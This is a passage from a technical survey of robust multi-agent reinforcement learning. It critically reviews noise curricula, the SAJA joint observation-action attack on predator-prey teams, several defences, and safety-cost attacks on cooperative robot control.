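A more promising approach is to drop the requirement that one policy be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that such a policy may not exist when an attacker falsifies one agent's observations, even if the agent has memory. But once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, their finite model always has an equilibrium between agent and attacker, and the agent's equilibrium policy is the one with the best worst-case return. Bovy and colleagues also obtain an equilibrium for uncertain dynamics and partial observation over a finite number of steps.

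The same idea covers all four uncertainties and any number of agents, whether they are teammates or opponents. It applies when the starting probabilities and the number of steps are fixed, the agents remember what they have seen, and nature has finitely many options for each reading, executed action, reward table and transition rule. Each agent faces a separate nature whose payoff is the negative of that agent's return. With $N$ agents, this makes a game of $2N$ players, each with finitely many deterministic plans, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which players may choose their plans at random. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others under its own worst case.

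This equilibrium is weaker than the one in Definition 1. It may change with the starting probabilities, and a team may still end up in a poor equilibrium such as "both right". It is very hard to compute, because the number of deterministic plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm of Kaplowitz and colleagues, which handles only one agent and only false observations, looks twelve steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that with no limit on the number of steps, computing an optimal policy under partial observation is undecidable even when the model is exact. For tasks as large as cooperative navigation, researchers therefore have to train policies without knowing how close those policies are to an equilibrium.

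## Training for two uncertainties at once with a curriculum

Agrawal and colleagues use a curriculum that first trains the agents without noise, then raises the noise in steps. Agents that already know how to cover the landmarks should need only small corrections at each new level. If they faced heavy noise from the first episode, they might never discover what earns reward.

### Curricula for a single agent

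Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, had already tried this with one agent playing Atari games while an attacker altered the screen. An attack of strength 10 can change each pixel by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Simply raising the strength in steps worked badly, so their method, BCL, makes two changes:

- At each strength it can train several times from the best policy so far and keep the best result.
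- It then tests that policy at higher strengths and can skip those the policy already withstands.

Repeated attempts greatly improved robustness. In the game BankHeist, where agents score about 1,300 without an attack, an agent trained with a plain curriculum scored 60 at strength 10. With up to three attempts per strength, an agent trained from the same starting policy and with the same training loss scored 1,224. Skipping mainly saves time, and its effect on robustness was mixed. One version with skipping scored 587 at strength 15, compared with 251 for its counterpart without skipping, but at strength 10 it scored 664, compared with 989 for the counterpart.

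Evidently a single training run can go wrong by chance, and the damage carries over to every later level. The highest level a curriculum reaches therefore depends partly on chance.

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces fixed steps with an uncertainty set whose size adapts during training. Its tests cover sensor noise, actuator noise and altered physics, but again use only one agent.

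### Raising two noise levels in turn

Agrawal and colleagues start from Robust-MADDPG and add the truncated normal noise described earlier to rewards, observations and actions. The truncation limits each error to twice the stated noise level and reduces the actual standard deviation to about 0.88 of that level. Noise levels for different variables are not comparable, because rewards in these tasks cover a much wider range than observations or actions. The standard particle world places agents and landmarks in a square two units wide, so observation noise of 1 can shift a coordinate by the full width of the square.

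With one uncertain variable, training runs like this:

1. Train without noise until the agents succeed.
2. Raise the noise by a fixed step.
3. Continue training the same policy at the new level until the agents succeed again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training no longer succeeds.

The last step is an interpretation. The loop in the printed algorithm ends when a flag called "converged" becomes true. If that flag meant success, training would stop after the first increase.

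With observation and action noise together, the two levels take turns:

1. Train without noise until the agents succeed, then skip ahead in observation noise.
2. Raise the action noise by one step, train with both noises at their current levels, and skip ahead in action noise.
3. Raise the observation noise by one step, train with both again, and skip ahead in observation noise.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3. When one noise reaches its limit, leave it there and go on raising the other.

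Agrawal and colleagues never define "skip ahead". If it works as in BCL, then once a team succeeds at observation noise 0.5, the curriculum tests it at higher levels. With a step of 0.1, a team that passes at 0.6 and 0.7 but fails at 0.8 would resume training at 0.8. The procedure for reward noise combined with observation or action noise is the same, except that the reward noise level never skips ahead, because reward noise affects only learning.

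This procedure borrows the skipping from BCL and leaves out the repeated attempts, which is unfortunate given what Wu and Vorobeychik found.

The curriculum also follows a single stepped path through the possible pairs of noise levels. If the steps are large for actions and small for observations, the team may reach its limit for action noise while its observations are still nearly exact, and the final policy could be quite different from one trained with the opposite step sizes. Agrawal and colleagues do not report their step sizes or try several.

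### One kind of noise in cooperative navigation

The table shows the highest noise at which the team in cooperative navigation still learned or performed the task, with and without the curriculum.

| Uncertain variable | Direct training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 9 | 47 |
| Observations | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Actions | 2.0 | 2.2 or 2.4 |

The curriculum clearly improved robustness to observation noise. At a noise level of 0.55, the team trained directly succeeded in 60% of episodes, while the team trained with the curriculum succeeded in 100%. The curriculum team's success rate was still 94% at a noise level of 1.1, then fell to 82% at 1.2.

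For actions, the paper contains three different limits for the curriculum: 2.0 in the text, 2.2 under a figure and 2.4 under a table. The success rates are 100% at 2.2 and 90% at 2.4, so the answer depends on whether exactly 90% counts as success. Direct training managed 93% at 2.0 and 78% at 2.2, which puts the gain at 10% or 20%. (The paper also disagrees with itself on reward noise. One caption raises the curriculum's limit to 48, a level that the table above it marks as a failure, and another gives the limit for direct training as 0 instead of 9.)

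The fivefold gain for rewards has limited practical use, because a reward curriculum begins with exact rewards, and a designer who has those can keep using them. The two figures also measure different things. Under direct training, the team had to learn the task with noise of 9, whereas under the curriculum it learned the task before the noise became heavy and at 47 mostly had to avoid forgetting it. It probably learned little new at the higher levels, since estimating a policy's return equally well at noise 47 takes about $(47/9)^2 \approx 27$ times as many runs as at noise 9. The result would matter more for a team that learns in a simulator and then keeps learning in the field, where its rewards are noisy.

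The curriculum is better suited to uncertainty in observations and actions, because simulators are exact and real sensors and motors are not. But a team that has reached noise level 1.1 has also trained at all the lower levels, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Agrawal and colleagues call the method sample-efficient without comparing it with direct training of the same total length.

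A team can succeed even when a reading may be wrong by the width of the playing field, because the errors are random and an agent's position depends on the sum of many moves. If every step brings a new, independent error, the errors partly cancel, and the agents get some of the benefit of averaging without any memory. At observation noise 1, the error averaged over 25 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.88 for a single reading.

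### Rewards combined with observations or actions

Training with reward noise of up to 29 lowered the observation noise the team could tolerate by roughly a third, from 1.1 with exact rewards to 0.7 or 0.8. The team's success rate was 95% at observation noise 0.7, 91% at 0.8 and 81% at 0.85. Agrawal and colleagues give 0.7 as the limit, but the 90% criterion they use in the other tasks would make it 0.8.

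With action noise there was hardly any loss. The reward noise rose to 50, slightly above the limit for reward noise alone, and the team still succeeded in 96% of episodes at action noise 2.4. Making the task harder should not raise the limit, so differences of this size between runs are probably due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues measured each success rate by running a trained model 1,000 times, which does not show how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

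### The observation-action grid

The most informative result is the success rate of the team trained with both observation and action noise. Each column shows one level of action noise.

| Observation noise | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 80% | 73% | 60% |
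| 0.8 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 93% | 80% | 75% | 67% | 60% | 42% | 36% | 26% |

The bottom right corner combines observation noise 1, which alone leaves 93% success, with action noise 3, which alone leaves 96%. If the two effects multiplied, the team would succeed in

$$0.93 \times 0.96 \approx 0.89$$

or 89% of episodes. It succeeded in 26%. The failure rates are 7% and 4% for the separate noises and 74% for both, nearly seven times the sum.

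In all 21 cells with both noises, the success rate is lower than the product of the rates under each noise alone. The gap is 2 percentage points at the mildest combination and 63 in the corner, where the success rate is 26%. With 1,000 test episodes, the sampling error on that 26% is only about 3 points either way. Some of the printed ± values are wrong. One cell shows a success rate of 1 ± 0.6, but a team that always succeeds has no variation. In the corner, the printed standard deviation is 0.23, but a yes-or-no outcome with a 26% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.44. The success rates are still plausible because they fall steadily along every row and column.

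Much of the gap probably arises because the separate rates are close to 100%. Even a rate of 96% doesn't show how near the team is to the point where it starts to fail badly. Raising the noise by 20%, from 1.0 to 1.2, lowered the rate of the team trained for observation noise alone from 98% to 82%. If sensor and motor errors of similar effect are independent and add up, as in the earlier example of two robots passing each other, the total error is 41% larger than either alone. That makes the fall to 26% easier to understand, though nobody could have predicted it from the separate rates of 93% and 96%.

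The grid also shows how much action noise the team can tolerate at each level of observation noise while succeeding at least 90% of the time. The limit is at least 3 with exact observations, 2 at observation noise 0.6, and 1.4 at 0.8. At observation noise 1, success falls below 90% at every nonzero level of action noise tested. Better cameras therefore make up for worse motors in this task, and testing each fault separately would not show this.

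The 26% may depend on how the team was trained. The paper reports the highest action noise only for exact observations, and the highest observation noise only for exact actions. It doesn't say which pairs of noise levels the staircase reached, so the corner, where both are highest, may be well beyond anything the team trained on. A team trained at the corner might do better.

Training for both kinds of noise did not much weaken the team against either one alone. With only observation noise, at level 1, it did slightly worse than the team trained just for that noise (93% versus 98%). With only action noise, at level 2.4, it did better than the team trained just for that noise (100% versus 90%). Learning to act on noisy observations may produce cautious movement that also helps when noise alters an action. Alternatively, the team trained just for action noise may have had an unlucky run at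 some level of the curriculum, which gave it no second attempt.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the method beats the baseline even with two uncertainties. However, the baseline trained with only one kind of noise at a time. The grid therefore shows what a curriculum can achieve with two noises, but not whether training directly on both would have done as well.

### Tasks with an opponent

In keep-away, Agrawal and colleagues disturbed only the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The curriculum again raised every limit, but the pattern was different.

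| Uncertain variable | Direct training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 40 | 43 |
| Observations | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Actions | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Curriculum training gives the smallest gain for reward noise here, although it gave the largest in cooperative navigation. The gain for action noise is over 50%, so the small gain in cooperative navigation does not generalize.

These limits come from a lenient test. An agent passes a noise level if it reaches the target within 100 steps in more than 90% of episodes, even if it doesn't stay there. By the stricter measure of Zhang and colleagues, the time spent on the target, reward noise of 3 was enough to ruin the performance of an agent trained with ordinary MADDPG. The long episode also helps against observation noise. At level 2.5, a coordinate can be wrong by more than twice the width of the square, but the errors can cancel out over the 100 steps.

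An undisturbed adversary can exploit the agent's mistakes, though the agent's noisy movement may also hide where it is going. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and it does not show what happens when both sides have bad sensors.

Agrawal and colleagues report the physical deception results only in bar charts without numerical values, and they don't define success. They describe the same pattern as in keep-away: the curriculum raised the limit for a single noise, and a team trained for two noises usually had a somewhat lower limit for each.

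But in both tasks they tested agents by raising one noise and setting the others to zero, even when the agents had trained on pairs. The only grid of simultaneous noise comes from the cooperative task. It is still unknown whether an opponent makes the combined loss steeper or milder than in cooperative navigation, although this is where one would expect cooperative and competitive tasks to differ.

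### What the experiments leave out

Agrawal and colleagues say that combining all three uncertainties makes learning difficult and reduces the final robustness, but they give no figures, which makes this negative result hard to use. Reward noise plays no part in testing, so one could fill the gap by training the same team with reward noise of, say, 10 or 20 and measuring the two-dimensional observation-action grid again. The region above 90% would probably shrink, since observation tolerance fell when rewards were noisy.

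All the noise is random, too. Averaging over 25 steps reduces the error from random noise to 0.18, but an attacker limited to the same range could shift every reading by 2 units in the same direction, and averaging would leave the full error of 2. An attack limited to 0.3 per reading would still do more lasting damage to an agent's aim than random noise at level 1. So the observation noise of 1.1 that the team tolerates can't be compared with the attack budgets of Han and colleagues.

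The tasks are also very small, with two or three agents on an empty plane. An agent that misreads its position there usually has time to recover, while in a crowded warehouse a single collision may block the aisle.

Agrawal and colleagues make several claims to be first. The broadest, which also appears in their NeurIPS workshop abstract, is that nobody had formulated the general problem before. This is true for the combination of all four variables, but Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall had treated uncertainty in rewards and dynamics together in 2011, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim to be the first to work on action uncertainty is harder to defend, because their own review of earlier research lists M3DDPG and several papers from 2020 and 2021 on teams in which an adversary disturbs members' actions. The new parts seem to be random noise on each agent's own actions and training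 for pairs of noises.

They also claim to be the first to use a curriculum for robustness among several agents, but a method called MAESTRO had done that for two-player games earlier in 2023.

### Choosing two difficulties together

In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) use a curriculum that changes the environment and the opponent instead of noise levels. They argue that a curriculum has to choose the two jointly because an opponent's strength depends on the environment. For instance, an aggressive opponent is most dangerous in an open arena, and a defensive one in winding corridors.

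The method measures difficulty by regret, which is how much more reward the best possible policy would get than the learning agent gets. In this example from the paper, each cell shows the agent's regret against one opponent in one environment.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
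| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A curriculum that chooses the environment and the opponent separately picks the ones with the highest average regret, which are environment 3 and opponent C. The agent's regret for that pair is 0.4. Its highest regret is 0.6, against opponent A in environment 1, but the curriculum misses this pair because neither opponent A nor environment 1 has the highest average.

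MAESTRO looks for such pairs in three repeated steps:

1. It keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training as opponents, each with its own store of difficult environments. It usually picks the opponent whose store contains the highest regret.
2. It either trains the agent in an environment from that store, or tries a random new environment and stores it if the regret is high. The agent learns only from stored environments.
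3. From time to time it adds a new frozen copy of the agent.

Freezing the opponents solves a non-stationarity problem. If they kept learning, earlier regret estimates would describe policies they no longer use.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LaserTag, a grid game in which two agents try to tag each other, and on a two-player car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of separate curricula for environments and opponents. MAESTRO did best overall on 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen. It also beat specialists trained only on the test environment for the same number of updates. When they measured the finished agents' regret, the environment and opponent pair with the highest regret was again not the pair they would get by choosing each separately by its average regret.

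MAESTRO's formal model allows its adjustable parameters to include changes in observations and dynamics, so a curriculum could vary noise levels instead of walls and race tracks. Testing pairs of noise levels might help, because success in the observation-action grid was 93% and 96% under each noise alone but 26% under both together. A curriculum that tested each noise alone would miss this drop, and both levels would look nearly mastered.

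Regret might also guide training better than success rates do. At some noise levels no policy can succeed, so further practice there is wasted. A low success rate does not distinguish these impossible tasks from ones the agents have yet to learn, but regret is low on impossible tasks because even the best policy fails. The best policy's return is unknown, so MAESTRO has to estimate regret.

Another difference is that MAESTRO can return to earlier settings, while the procedure of Agrawal and colleagues only raises the noise. In LaserTag, MAESTRO first chose increasingly large mazes, then returned to smaller ones once the opponents had improved, because close encounters had become the harder test.

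Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but they do not prove that training will reach one. Their theorem and experiments cover only two competing players, and they leave teams to future work. The evidence for joint curricula therefore comes from competitive tasks, while the evidence for interacting noises comes from a cooperative task.

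### Methods from 2024 to 2026

A search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no method that trains several agents with wrong observations, actions and rewards at the same time. The search was limited and could have missed such a paper, particularly since authors use different names for the same disturbance. Most of the papers it found study either uncertainty in one variable or curricula without simultaneous noise.

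Two theses develop curriculum training further. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) extends curricula over opponents and dynamics to cooperative and competitive tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) includes MAESTRO and a method that searches for weaknesses in trained football teams.

*Curriculum Imitation Learning of Distributed Multi-Robot Policies* (2025) combines a curriculum with noise in what the robots perceive. The robots learn by imitating an expert, so reward noise does not arise. The curriculum improved every measure in both tasks. More robots completed the tasks as the noise rose, even though each policy was tested with the same noise it was trained with. Noise also reduced fluctuations in training, so it may have partly helped the robots learn.

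Other recent methods, such as the one used for Ahmed's path-finding agents, disturb only the observations and do not raise the difficulty in steps. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) trains small drones to keep their distance when satellite positioning is degraded or falsified. The drones first learn with correct positions, and the resulting policy then serves as a fixed teacher. In the second phase, each round of training uses a new, randomly drawn rate of corruption, while the reward stays exact. This avoids the risk that one bad stage spoils all the later ones, but it sometimes gives the drones a hard case early.

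Theory has moved in a similar direction. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) lets agents collect data from harmful environments within the uncertainty set as well as from the nominal one, much as engineers set a simulator to difficult conditions. This could reveal failures that never occur under nominal dynamics, the kind that caused difficulty in the online setting of Farhat and colleagues. However, the paper still considers uncertainty only in the dynamics.

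*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) makes a comparison that Agrawal and colleagues do not. It trains a language model that uses software tools, once with noise of fixed complexity and once with noise that becomes more complex during training. The gradual version learned more stably and performed better. This supports using a curriculum, though a single agent calling tools has no teammates whose behaviour shifts while it learns.

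Among methods for teams, the closest match is that of Lee and colleagues (2026), who disturb observations and actions together in training and leave the rewards exact. One of their tests combines two random disturbances. At every step, one agent's observation receives Gaussian noise, and with a probability of 30% one agent has to take a random action. The teams they compare include one trained only on the noisy observations and another trained only on the random actions, so each of these two teams also faces a disturbance it was not trained on.

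## Disturbing observations and actions together at test time

Agrawal and colleagues used random noise in their observation-action grid, but an attacker can choose both errors deliberately. *SAJA* (2025), by Guo, Liu and Zhou, presents such an attack, the State-Action Joint Attack. It targets trained teams, so it does not alter rewards. According to the paper, only one earlier study, MARLSafe, had disturbed several variables, and it did not examine how they interact.

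### The game and its two limits

In the underlying game, the agents share one reward and an attacker sees the true state $s$. At each step the attacker adds an error $\delta_s$ to what the agents see and an error $\delta_a$ to the joint action they choose. If $\mu$ denotes the agents' policies, the environment carries out the joint action $\mu(s + \delta_s) + \delta_a$.

The two errors have separate limits, $\|\delta_s\| \le \varepsilon_s$ and $\|\delta_a\| \le \varepsilon_a$. In the main experiments, each number in an observation can change by up to 0.02 and each component of an action by up to 0.05. Actions range from −1 to 1, so the action limit is 2.5% of the range. Both errors are much smaller than those in the random-noise grid. The attacker may also be restricted to a subset of the agents, which it redraws at every step.

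### First the reading, then the action

The best attack would plan over the whole episode, which is far too hard to compute. SAJA settles for lowering the critic's estimate at the current step:

$$\min_{\delta_s,\,\delta_a}\ Q\big(s + \delta_s,\ \mu(s + \delta_s) + \delta_a\big)$$

Even this is awkward to solve for both errors at once, because the first error also changes the action that the second one alters. The attack therefore searches first for a harmful reading, then holds that reading fixed and searches for a harmful change to the resulting action. Each search takes twenty small steps along the gradient and cuts the error back whenever it exceeds the limit.

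The order matters because two errors computed separately can cancel. Suppose an agent would push right with force 0.50, and a false reading reduces this to 0.42. An action error that reduces the force by another 0.05 brings it to 0.37. An action error planned without knowledge of the false reading might instead add 0.05, reversing more than half of the first reduction.

Both stages maximise the same kind of objective:

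$$-\alpha\, Q + \beta\, \|a - a^{(0)}\|$$

Here $a^{(0)}$ is the joint action the agents would have chosen with correct readings, and the weights are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$. The first term follows the critic. The second rewards any large change in behaviour, which is useful when the critic is inaccurate and its gradient points the wrong way. (The weights look lopsided, but estimated returns are much larger numbers than these distances.)

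Lin and colleagues' cruder attack on a StarCraft team showed that a large change in behaviour need not be harmful. The supporting theorem establishes only that the loss of value is at most a constant times the square root of the behaviour change. This rules out great harm from small changes but does not establish how much harm large changes do. The theorem also measures change by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite whenever a deterministic policy, like those tested, changes its action.

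The combination seems to work in practice. It produced the lowest reward in 12 of the 15 settings with defended teams. On average, the team earned 3.2 points less than under an attack that relied almost entirely on the critic, and 2.0 less than under one that relied on distance. Rewards in these settings ranged from about 114 to 316.

Oddly, the objective evaluates the critic at the false state, although the damage happens in the true one. A reading that places the prey far away may therefore get a low estimate simply because the situation looks bad, even if it hardly changes what the agent does.

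### What an accurate critic does not guarantee

*SAJA* claims that planning one step at a time costs the attacker little. If the critic's error never exceeds $\epsilon_Q$, the stated gap between this attack and the best attack over the whole episode is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

With the $\gamma = 0.85$ used in the experiments, this is about 13 times the critic's largest error.

The bound fails even for a perfect critic. Suppose the attacker can steer the team into situation A or situation B. In A, the team loses 1 point immediately and nothing later. B is harmless unless the attack continues, in which case the team loses 10 points at the next step. The critic estimates returns without an attack, so it correctly rates B as harmless. The one-step attacker therefore chooses A and reduces the team's return by 1. The best attacker chooses B and reduces it by $0.85 \times 10 =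 8.5$. The gap between the two attackers is 7.5, but the bound gives a gap of zero because $\epsilon_Q = 0$.

The printed proof wrongly discards a term for the difference between the team's value with and without an attack. That difference is the harm the attack does, so it can't be assumed small. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best pair of errors, which a two-stage gradient search isn't guaranteed to do. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the losses measured below are close to the worst case.

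### Predator-prey under attack

Guo, Liu and Zhou attacked the predators in two versions of predator-prey, one with three agents and one prey and one with six agents and two prey. They trained the predators with MADDPG and with FACMAC, a method for continuous actions published by Peng and others in 2021. In FACMAC, each agent has its own small critic, and a mixing network combines their estimates into one value for the team, much as in QMIX. Each policy learns from the gradient of this team value.

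The comparisons include the observation stage alone, the action stage alone, and random errors that move every number up or down by the full limit, with equal probability. Each figure is averaged over 2,500 episodes. The table shows how many points the team lost when the attacker disturbed three agents at each step.

| Team | Reward without attack | Random errors in both | Observation attack | Action attack | Joint attack |
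|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, FACMAC | 194.7 | 17.4 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| 3 agents, MADDPG | 134.6 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 agents, FACMAC | 311.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| 6 agents, MADDPG | 33.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The largest loss, 19.3 points, is 9.9% of the team's reward. The same team lost 5.2% with one attacked agent and 7.7% with two. The six-agent MADDPG team lost almost nothing, but it had learned so little that it had little reward to lose. A gradient attack depends on a critic that has learned something, so a small loss under SAJA can indicate poor training as well as robustness. Reward noise during training could also make a team look robust by damaging the critic.

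The random errors deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Against the three-agent FACMAC team, random errors in both observations and actions did 90% as much damage as the joint attack. Random observation errors did more damage than the computed observation attack in all twelve undefended settings, but the action attack did more damage than random action errors in eleven of the twelve.

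SAJA's observation stage appears to be defective. On the three-agent FACMAC team, it typically changed the agents' actions less than random errors did, although its objective rewards large changes. This may be partly because it queries the critic with a false state. Random observation errors followed by the computed action attack might well have done more harm than SAJA, but nobody seems to have tried that combination. The losses in the table are best read as a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do with errors of this size.

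### Is the joint harm more than additive?

The paper reports "synergy" because the joint attack did more damage than either single-stage attack in 10 of 12 undefended settings. But the joint attack could perturb observations by up to 0.02 and actions by up to 0.05, while each single-stage attack could perturb only one of them. The joint attack should therefore do more damage even if the two effects simply add up.

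A stricter test subtracts the two single losses from the joint loss. For the three-agent FACMAC team in the table this gives

$$19.3 - (5.5 + 15.3) = -1.5$$

so the joint attack did slightly less than the sum. It exceeded the sum in 5 of the 12 undefended settings, and over all twelve the total joint loss was 94% of the total of the separate losses. With defended teams it exceeded the sum in 11 of 15 settings, and the total was 110%.

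These differences are within the noise. The reward varies so much between episodes that a single comparison has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points for most teams, assuming that episodes are independent. For the defended teams, the average excess is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. One of the larger excesses, 4.4 points for an M3DDPG team with two attacked agents, may also depend on a copying error, because the reward reported under the observation attack has the same average and spread, to two decimals, as with one attacked agent.

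The results are therefore compatible with the two effects simply adding, unlike those of the random-noise grid. The size of the errors probably explains much of this difference. When a team's return changes smoothly, the effects of two very small errors add up almost exactly, and their interaction becomes visible only as both grow. In predator-prey the reward also accumulates gradually, while an episode of cooperative navigation either succeeds or fails. SAJA's errors may have been too small to bring a team near the point where it starts to fail.

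In a separate experiment that compared attacks with the same total perturbation, Guo, Liu and Zhou attacked all three agents of the FACMAC team. They split each of five totals, from 0.02 to 0.10, between observations and actions in eleven ways. A joint attack with 0.03 on each did about as much harm as an action-only attack with 0.08, so by this measure attacking both is more effective than attacking actions alone.

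The joint attack looks less effective when compared with an attack on observations alone. With limits of 0.03 on observations and 0.03 on actions, a total of 0.06, it did roughly as much harm as an observation attack with a limit of only 0.04. If larger disturbances do more harm, an attacker allowed a total of 0.06 should disturb only the observations. The paper argues that the joint attack is harder to detect because the largest error in any single number is 0.03 instead of 0.04, but it did not test a detector. Adding the two limits is questionable anyway, because an error of 0.01 in a position isn't comparable to an error of 0.01 in a force.

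### Defences built for one variable

Three defences took part, each designed for one kind of error:

- **ATLA** trains an adversary network that adds errors to the agents' observations and earns reward when the team loses it. The team and the adversary train in alternation, so the team keeps meeting new attacks.
- **PAAD** divides the adversary's work. A "director" network picks the action that would lead to low reward, and a gradient search then finds a false reading that makes the policy choose something close to it. The team trains on those readings.
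- **M3DDPG** trains each policy against slightly worsened actions by the other agents.

The first two come from research on single agents, and Guo, Liu and Zhou adapted them to teams. The table again shows points lost when three agents are attacked.

| Team | Reward without attack | Observation attack | Action attack | Joint attack | Reward left under joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, MADDPG, undefended | 134.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 127.3 |
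| with PAAD | 140.4 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 130.7 |
| with ATLA | 122.3 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 113.8 |
| with M3DDPG | 136.3 | −0.2 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 127.4 |
| 6 agents, FACMAC, undefended | 311.6 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 296.6 |
| with PAAD | 314.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 299.3 |
| with ATLA | 316.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 306.2 |

All three defended MADDPG teams lost a larger share of their reward to the joint attack than the undefended team did, between 6.6% and 7.0% compared with 5.4%. The paper suggests that better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients to exploit, which is possible. Even so, under the joint attack (last column), the PAAD team earned more than the undefended team, and the M3DDPG team earned the same. Only the ATLA team earned less, and it was already 9% behind without an attack.

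ATLA did help the six-agent team, which lost a third less than the undefended team and kept nearly ten points more. The abstract's claim that existing defences "cannot defend" against the attack is therefore too strong, though one trained team per method is weak evidence either way. The PAAD and ATLA teams also trained for 4 million steps, twice as many as the undefended teams.

The test could show little about the observation defences, because the observation attack took less than 3 points from the undefended MADDPG team. M3DDPG's training barely prepared it for the joint attack, since it shifted actions by only 0.001 times the critic's gradient. For that shift to reach the attack's limit of 0.05, the estimated return would have to change by 50 per unit of action, which is probably more than the team's whole discounted return. The results are therefore better evidence about these settings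 than about whether a defence against wrong actions also works against joint errors.

A team trained against joint attacks is the obvious missing candidate. The interaction-breaking method of Lee and colleagues (2026) comes closest, but their attack is different and much harsher. On three small StarCraft maps, its settings let it replace one agent's action at every step.

| Training | 3 Marines | 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots |
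|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.0% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| QMIX with ATLA | 0.0% | 14.6% | 9.4% |
| QMIX with the joint attack | 78.3% | 91.7% | 78.7% |

These are win rates under the joint attack. Training against false observations hardly helped, while training against both disturbances restored most of the wins. The team in the last row had an advantage because it trained against the same type of attack used in the test, though with different random seeds. In a test on another map with one allied unit disabled, leaving either the observation or the action disturbance out of training lowered the win rate substantially.

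### Harm that the reward does not register

SAJA's damage is measured in lost reward, but a team can become dangerous without losing reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams whose training separately limits unsafe behaviour. The agents share a team reward, and each has a safety cost. The team tries to maximise the reward while keeping every agent's expected cost below a threshold.

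The attack disturbs only observations, and only those of a randomly chosen subset of agents. It reverses SAJA's order by first picking the actions it wants from the compromised agents, then searching for false observations that make their policies choose those actions. One version, MinMax-C, picks the actions with the highest estimated safety cost.

In one task, six agents control two robotic hands that turn objects. Each step in which a certain finger bends beyond its permitted range adds 1 to the safety cost. The table lists the reward and safety cost per episode for four training methods when three agents receive false readings.

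| Training method | No attack | Random noise | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 / 0.0 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 626.6 / 21.4 |
| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 497.4 / 128.8 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 634.9 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 501.9 / 46.9 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

Under MinMax-C, every team broke the safety rule more often but earned slightly more reward than before, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed anything wrong. Random noise caused just as many violations in two of the four teams, but it also lowered their reward, which would have warned the operator. Safety rules usually forbid actions that would increase reward, so an attack that makes agents break the rules can raise it. Similarly, the reward losses of 1% to 10% under SAJA may understate the harm wherever collisions matter but barely affect the reward.

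Zhu and colleagues also ask whether harm adds up, but across agents instead of variables. They define "non-separable safety coupling" as the cost increase from changing several agents' actions together, minus the sum of the increases from changing each agent's actions alone. This is the same subtraction applied to SAJA above. They report no measured values for it, but they prove an upper bound on the one-step cost increase that grows with $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of compromised agents. From this they infer that compromising more agents may do more harm than enlarging the errors.

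The square comes from the way they prove the bound. Their own assumptions limit how much one agent's false reading changes its behaviour (at most $L\varepsilon$ in total variation) and how much one agent's action changes the expected cost (at most $B$). Switching the agents from true to false readings one at a time, each switch adds at most $L\varepsilon B$, so the total is at most

$$m\,L\,\varepsilon\,B$$

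This bound grows in proportion to $m$, and the data look closer to that than to quadratic growth. For WCMASAC, MinMax-C raised the cost by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 with one, two and three compromised agents. Quadratic growth from 6.0 would have given 24 with two agents and 54 with three.

### How much the unaffected agents can repair

The other agents may hide some of the harm by compensating for it. Zhu and colleagues define "cooperative resistance" as a change in the unaffected agents' actions that lowers the safety cost. They prove that when a small deviation by the compromised agents raises this cost, the unaffected agents have a response that cancels the increase, up to an error that vanishes faster than the deviation. The result requires that the team is exactly at its safety limit, that the cost changes smoothly with the actions, and that the unaffected agents have some influence on the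 cost.

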